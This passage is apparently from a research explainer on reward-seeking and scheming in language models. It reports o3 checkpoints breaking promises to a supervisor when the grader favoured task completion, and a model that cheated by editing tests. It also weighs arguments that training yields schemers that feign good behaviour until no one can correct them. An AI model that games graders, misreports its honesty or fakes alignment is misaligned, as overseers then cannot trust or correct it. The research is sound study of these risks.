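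The fuller account in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains how they did this. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents for one copy stated that the grader prefers a harmless coding style f, such as double quotation marks, while the developers prefer the opposite style. The other copy got the same claims with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted and never how a model responded. The measure is

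grader gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and the developers don't) − (rate of f when the developers want f and the grader doesn't).

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the developers, and 0 for one that ignores both. Describing only the grader's preference had not worked, because models tended to infer that the other parties wanted the same thing.

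Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints from one o3 training run. On average over 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly favored the grader as reinforcement learning went on, whether the opposing party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Their choices between those other parties changed much less. If later checkpoints had only become better at learning from documents, those choices would probably have shifted too.

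They then replaced coding style with honesty. A model had to promise its supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late checkpoint would have looked very honest to someone who tested it only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

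Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose training was known. One was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where it learned to cheat by editing the tests. The cheating model's average grader gap on one coding style was 86 points, against 33 for the original model. A second cheating model showed a smaller rise, from 2 to 15. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the leadership and one to please the user. The measure mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four evaluations. They attribute this to weak training of that model rather than to the measure, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

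The evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed more than the models' beliefs. Still, the two copies differed only in which party wanted what, so the large gap in the late checkpoint is good evidence that its honesty depended on the grader.

The reason reinforcement learning had this effect is less clear. The rule "do what the grader rewards" works in almost every training environment, so it could replace many separate rules, and a learner that favours short descriptions might adopt it for that reason. But graders make mistakes, and a model that follows the grader scores higher wherever the grader rewards something its developers didn't intend. In those cases the training data favour reward-seeking directly, whether or not the learner prefers simple rules. Telling these explanations apart would require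 repeating the training with a grader that makes no such mistakes and checking whether the gap still grows.

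## Arguments from simplicity about the goals of advanced AI

Nobody can run a separating test on a system that doesn't exist yet, so predictions about the goals of much more capable models rest partly on argument. A well-known argument uses simplicity to predict *scheming*, in which a model behaves well in training because this will help it gain power for some other goal later. It can be set out like this:

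1. Among goals that would earn equally high reward, training favours the simplest.
2. Many goals, including some very simple ones, would lead a capable model to behave well in training as a means to an end.
3. The intended goal is more complex than the simplest of these goals, by enough to affect which one training produces.
4. Training is therefore unlikely to produce the intended goal.

Suppose a model wants there to be as much gold as possible in the long run, and understands that its developers are training it. If it neglects its users to pursue gold, training will change its goal, and less gold will result. So it helps its users until nobody can correct it. A model that wanted stamps would have the same reason to help, and both would earn as much reward in training as a model that just wanted to be helpful.

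The intended goal also has alternatives that involve less planning, such as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least about as plausible.

### Short programs, few parameters and high probability

In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith complains that people who use the argument are often vague about what "simple" means, and he separates two meanings. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has defended such arguments, mainly means the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a language such as Python. This length depends on the language, and Carlsmith doesn't want to assume that the choice is harmless. He prefers to define simplicity by how many parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. That is hard to measure too, but parameters are a resource that training has to work with.

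Carlsmith warns against a third usage, in which "simpler" just means "more probable". In this sense, one could call "the murderer is a man" simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". But if simple goals are probable by definition, premise 1 is true whatever networks do. Nobody can use it to predict anything, because they would have to show that training was likely to produce a goal before they could call that goal simple.

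With an independent measure, premise 1 becomes a claim that could be false. Carlsmith is most convinced by the argument that an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other work, which should raise the model's reward. He also mentions evidence that random networks tend to compute simple functions, but points out that one common explanation of this bias doesn't apply to goals. On that explanation, networks favour simple functions because patterns in the world tend to be simple, so the bias helps them make correct predictions. Goals can't be correct in a comparable way unless there are objective moral facts.

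*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses a more exact measure related to parameter counting, the *local learning coefficient*. Around a solution there are other weight settings that perform almost as well, and the coefficient measures how quickly their volume shrinks as the allowed gap in performance narrows. If a solution fixes only a few weights, this volume shrinks slowly and the coefficient is low. The paper proves that the coefficient governs which policies receive most of the probability in a Bayesian version of reinforcement learning. From this it predicts that training should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. In a gridworld, regret did fall in sudden steps while the coefficient rose.

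The gridworld result gives some support to premise 1, since the agent began with simple policies. However, it left them for complex ones that earned more reward. Premise 1 is about goals that earn the same reward, and the result doesn't show which of those an agent would keep.

### How much a simple goal saves

Carlsmith accepts that schemers probably can have simpler goals, but doubts that the difference is large. He first estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept such as honesty. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them for such concepts, and has at least 10,000 of these concepts, each takes about a million parameters on average. A goal that avoided the concept would therefore save about a millionth of the model's capacity.

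Even that is too generous to the argument, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty. It can't convincingly pretend to be honest without understanding what its developers want. The relevant quantity is therefore the number of extra parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. One can think of this as adding a *pointer*, an instruction to pursue whatever is stored at a certain place in the model's picture of the world. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion, it can give each a different 50-bit address. At one parameter per bit, pointing to a typical concept takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing to the one that needs the fewest, or one twenty-billionth of the model's total.

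Whether 50 parameters is a small difference depends on why simplicity matters. If it matters because a simpler goal leaves more parameters free to increase reward, 50 in a trillion is negligible. But if training resembled a draw from a prior that halves a goal's weight for each additional bit, a 50-bit difference would make the simpler goal about a quadrillion times as likely. Carlsmith's estimate therefore defeats premise 3 only on the first view. However, the small networks that split between two rules for forming questions didn't seem to follow the prior that the second view assumes, at least when researchers estimated description lengths by hand.

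If strong selection for simplicity alone determined a model's goal, a model trained to collect gold coins should end up with the simplest long-term goal of all. Carlsmith's example is maximising hydrogen, which might never have come up in training. He finds this hard to believe, and most stories about scheming involve a goal with some connection to the training tasks. We could repair the prediction by assuming that concepts that matter in training become easier to pursue. But the intended goal and the reward itself matter more in training than almost anything else, so they would become easier to pursue too.

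Premises 1 and 2 are also in tension. A schemer behaves well to protect its goal from being changed. If training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones even while the model behaves well, the goal won't survive anyway, and the model has less reason to pretend.

### Counting goals

Some versions of the argument rely on the number of goals instead of their simplicity. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. So there are many more possible schemers, and training will probably produce one. Carlsmith distinguishes this *counting argument* from the simplicity argument; the number of possible schemers doesn't make any particular one simple.

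Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. Nearly all the functions that fit the 992 examples get almost every other problem wrong, and one chosen at random would get about one new problem in 20,000 right. Yet trained networks do generalize to new sums.

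Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain why ordinary training finds better ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced such functions by rewarding networks for errors on held-out data. These networks were nearly perfect on their training examples but scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing on new ones. Ordinary training found a network that scored 98.5 per cent on new examples, even though the bad solutions were nearby in weight space.

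Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't infer what training will produce by counting the possibilities of each kind. Counting this way means treating every possibility as equally likely, so the answer depends on how one divides them up. For example, dividing them into "the model schemes" and "it doesn't" gives scheming a 50 per cent chance. The no-free-lunch theorem relies on the same kind of equal weighting. They therefore deny that premise 2, even if true, makes the conclusion likely.

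They also reject premise 1 as a reason to expect schemers. If "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives short names to likely things, it is only another word for "likely". If it refers to the biases observed in networks, they think the evidence counts against schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices subtle signs that nobody can stop it. They put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at 0.1 per cent or less.

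Hubinger replies that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs that implement a function. A simple function has far more of them, because anyone can pad a short program with irrelevant code. A file of a million bytes holds 8 million bits. If a table of the training examples fills half the file, there are 2^(4,000,000) ways to fill the rest, whereas a general rule that takes 1,000 bits leaves 2^(7,999,000) ways. Counting programs therefore predicts that a learner will find the general rule, as networks do. The same count applied to goals favours those that take the fewest bits to state, so the counting argument becomes an argument from simplicity again.

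This is a good answer to the comparison with memorising, but it doesn't show that schemers are likely. Hubinger acknowledges that the case for deception in neural networks depends on assumptions that could well be wrong. Belrose and Pope see no reason why arguments about computer programs should carry over to networks. The equivalent count for a network is the share of weight space that leads to each goal. Experiments that compared trained networks with randomly sampled ones suggest that these shares matter, but nobody has measured them for goals like helpfulness or gold.

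Good generalization shows that training doesn't pick at random among all the functions that fit the data, but it doesn't show which goal a model learns when two goals would both generalize. The new sums come from the same source as the training sums, and a schemer would do as well on ordinary new cases as a model with the intended goal. The CoinRun agents also did well on new levels until the experimenters moved the coin.

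Belrose and Pope also object, more radically, that goals are only a way of describing patterns in behaviour, so a network needn't contain a separate component that holds its goal. If so, there may be nothing whose length we could compare, and premise 3 loses its clear meaning. Carlsmith shares some of this doubt, because he thinks a model's goals may be mixed up with the rest of its reasoning. But people's goals are surely mixed up with the rest of their thinking too, and people do scheme, so the objection counts more against precise calculations of a goal's length than against the possibility of scheming.

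### Cheap to state, costly to follow

A goal that is short to describe can require a lot of reasoning. A model whose goal is to help a user can work directly on the user's question. A model whose goal is to get gold first has to work out that it is in training, that good answers protect its goal, and that it should therefore give a good answer. Only then can it start on the question. It also has to watch for the point at which good behaviour stops serving its goal.

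How much a schemer's extra reasoning counts against it depends again on the measure. Levin's measure adds one bit each time the running time doubles, so a schemer whose goal is 20 bits shorter could run about a million times slower before losing its advantage, and the extra reasoning would make almost no difference. But a network can do only a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, and any computation it uses for its own plans is unavailable for the task.

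Suppose, for illustration, that a schemer uses 1 per cent of its computation for these plans. Its simpler goal saves at most 50 parameters in a trillion, or 0.000000005 per cent. Parameters and computation aren't interchangeable, so we can't simply subtract one figure from the other. Still, the most convincing reason for premise 1 was that training favours whatever frees resources for earning reward, and by that reasoning the schemer seems to lose more than it gains. Carlsmith adds that the extra reasoning may require parameters, which would reduce or cancel the saving.

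A defender of the argument can answer that the extra reasoning might take much less than 1 per cent of the model's computation. The model could work out once that it should behave well for now, and rely on that conclusion afterwards. Hubinger also expects the amount of computation to matter less as networks grow, because larger networks have room for algorithms that need more steps, so training can select the simplest from a wider range. If so, small models could be poor evidence about large ones, since the extra computation might keep training from selecting models that reason this way only when the models are small.

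### Imitation as the simplest solution

Premise 3 may also be wrong about which solution is simplest. A language model learns to predict what people write during pretraining, so it needs something like an internal function for predicting what a particular person would say in a particular context. If developers then train the model to respond as a careful human assistant would, it can call this function and output the result. It can do this without having a long-term goal or considering the consequences of its answer.

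In an efficient program, names that occur often are short. A function or concept that accounts for a share q of all the names in the program takes about −log₂ q bits to mention. Suppose one name in a thousand refers to the function that predicts people, and one in a million refers to gold. Mentioning the function then takes about 10 bits and mentioning gold about 20, and a schemer must also specify that it should maximise the amount of gold in the long run. With these invented frequencies, the imitator is shorter even though human behaviour is far more complicated than gold, because pretraining has already built the function that predicts people.

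Published text can also change these lengths. An algorithm built from four names of 15 bits each takes 60 bits to write out. If people discuss the algorithm so much that the model learns it as one of the trillion most notable things, a pointer to it takes only about 40 bits. Describing a deceptive strategy in detail online could therefore make that strategy simpler for later models.

But the calculation treats the network as a compact program that can reuse any of its parts by name, which describes current networks poorly. It also assumes that training chooses between algorithms by length alone. Imitation also has less desirable variants. For example, a model that predicts "whatever answer the training data would contain here" is about as short as the imitator and does equally well in training, but may behave very badly on questions unlike any in the data. An honest imitator also misses reward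 that a model could get by fooling the grader in ways a careful assistant wouldn't try. So imitation is a strong candidate when developers train a model on human examples, and a weaker one during long reinforcement learning with an imperfect grader.

### Ranking the two goals in CoinRun

The dispute over premise 3 is easier to see with two well-understood goals, such as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level in CoinRun.

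| Measure | Simpler goal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Length in English | Reach the coin | 14 characters, against 26 for "reach the end of the level" |
| Ease of computing from pixels | Reach the end | The agent can keep moving right without recognising a coin |
| What a pretrained model represents | Probably the coin, for a model trained on captioned pictures | Captions name objects, but a single picture may not show where a level ends |

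The English ranking is fragile, since "go right" is shorter than either phrase and describes much the same behaviour as reaching the end. The ranking by pixels matches what the agents did, but they were trained from random weights, and an agent built on a pretrained model might be different. A model pretrained on captioned pictures could already have a feature for coins. A model pretrained to predict videos of platform games might represent progress through the level more strongly than coins, because the view keeps scrolling and coins seldom affect what comes next.

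An experimenter could check this before training any agent, using pictures in which the coin and the end of the level vary independently to measure how much each changes the pretrained model's average activations. Simple probes relied on the feature that changed the activations more. The experimenter could therefore predict the agent's goal from this measurement, then train the agent and move the coin to test the prediction.

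For advanced AI, the third row is probably the most relevant, because developers start from pretrained models, but it doesn't clearly favour either side. Pretrained models represent helpfulness and honesty in great detail, so the intended goal takes little extra information to specify. But they also represent malicious characters, and fine-tuning on insecure code was enough to make a model behave like one. How complex the intended goal is depends on the model, so anyone who calls it complex has to specify which model they mean.

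### Traits that work in every environment

Another way to predict goals is to ask which tendencies training strengthens, without first deciding which are simple. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) suggests describing models in terms that match how training changes them. A *cognitive pattern*, in this sense, is a computation inside the model that influences its actions and that selection can strengthen or weaken. A pattern might be "check what the grader wants", or something as narrow as "use a loop for this kind of problem".

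Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework called *trait selection decomposition* in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and they verified it on several models and training set-ups. They aim to identify which pressures spread misaligned traits, so that developers can remove the cause. The framework predicts that if the total amount of computation stays the same, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

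A small calculation, much cruder than their framework, shows why one might expect this. Suppose training consists of 10,000 episodes, and each episode adds 0.003 bits to the weight of every strategy that works in its environment. Reward-seeking works in every environment but starts with 20 bits less weight than a local habit, which works in only one.

| Environments | Gain of each local habit | Gain of reward-seeking | Result |
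|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 bits | 30 bits | Local habit ahead by 20 bits |
| 2 | 15 bits | 30 bits | Local habit ahead by 5 bits |
| 10 | 3 bits | 30 bits | Reward-seeking ahead by 7 bits |

With one environment, the local habit keeps its initial advantage of a million to one. With ten environments and the same total training, reward-seeking ends up more than a hundred times as likely as the habit in each environment. *Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern in a separate toy model, where reward-seeking could start out very unlikely and still dominate if the training was diverse enough.

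The prediction resembles premise 1, since a strategy that works everywhere may also be the simplest. But in this calculation, a strategy's length has no effect after the start. A long, complicated strategy that worked everywhere would spread as fast as a short one that did, and faster than a short habit that worked in only one environment.

Varied training doesn't single out reward-seeking. In the discussion of *Physics of RL*, a reader points out that arithmetic, which isn't a form of reward-seeking, probably also generalizes well across environments. "Do what the user intended" would also work in most environments. Varied training could strengthen that goal as much as it strengthens reward-seeking, except where graders make mistakes that reward-seekers exploit.

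The model's starting point also matters. In the calculation, training can strengthen a strategy that the model almost never uses, but real reinforcement learning can only reward what the model does. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines "rich-get-richer" effects, in which the strategies a model already uses get most of the reinforcement. If these effects are strong, a model that starts out following its users' intentions might keep doing so however varied its training is.

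In a direct test, researchers would give identical copies of one pretrained model the same amount of reinforcement learning, spread over 1, 10 or 100 kinds of environment. They would then measure each copy's grader gap, the difference that Højmark and colleagues used to detect reward-seeking in o3. The framework predicts a larger gap after more varied training. Giving half the copies graders without known mistakes would show whether variety has this effect by itself. Researchers should also repeat the test with copies that differ in how often they think about the grader at the start of training.

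In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the test to checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the increase in reward-seeking seen in o3. Such training therefore doesn't always produce a detectable preference for the grader. The result doesn't refute the prediction about variety, because that would require comparing training runs that differ in variety and little else.
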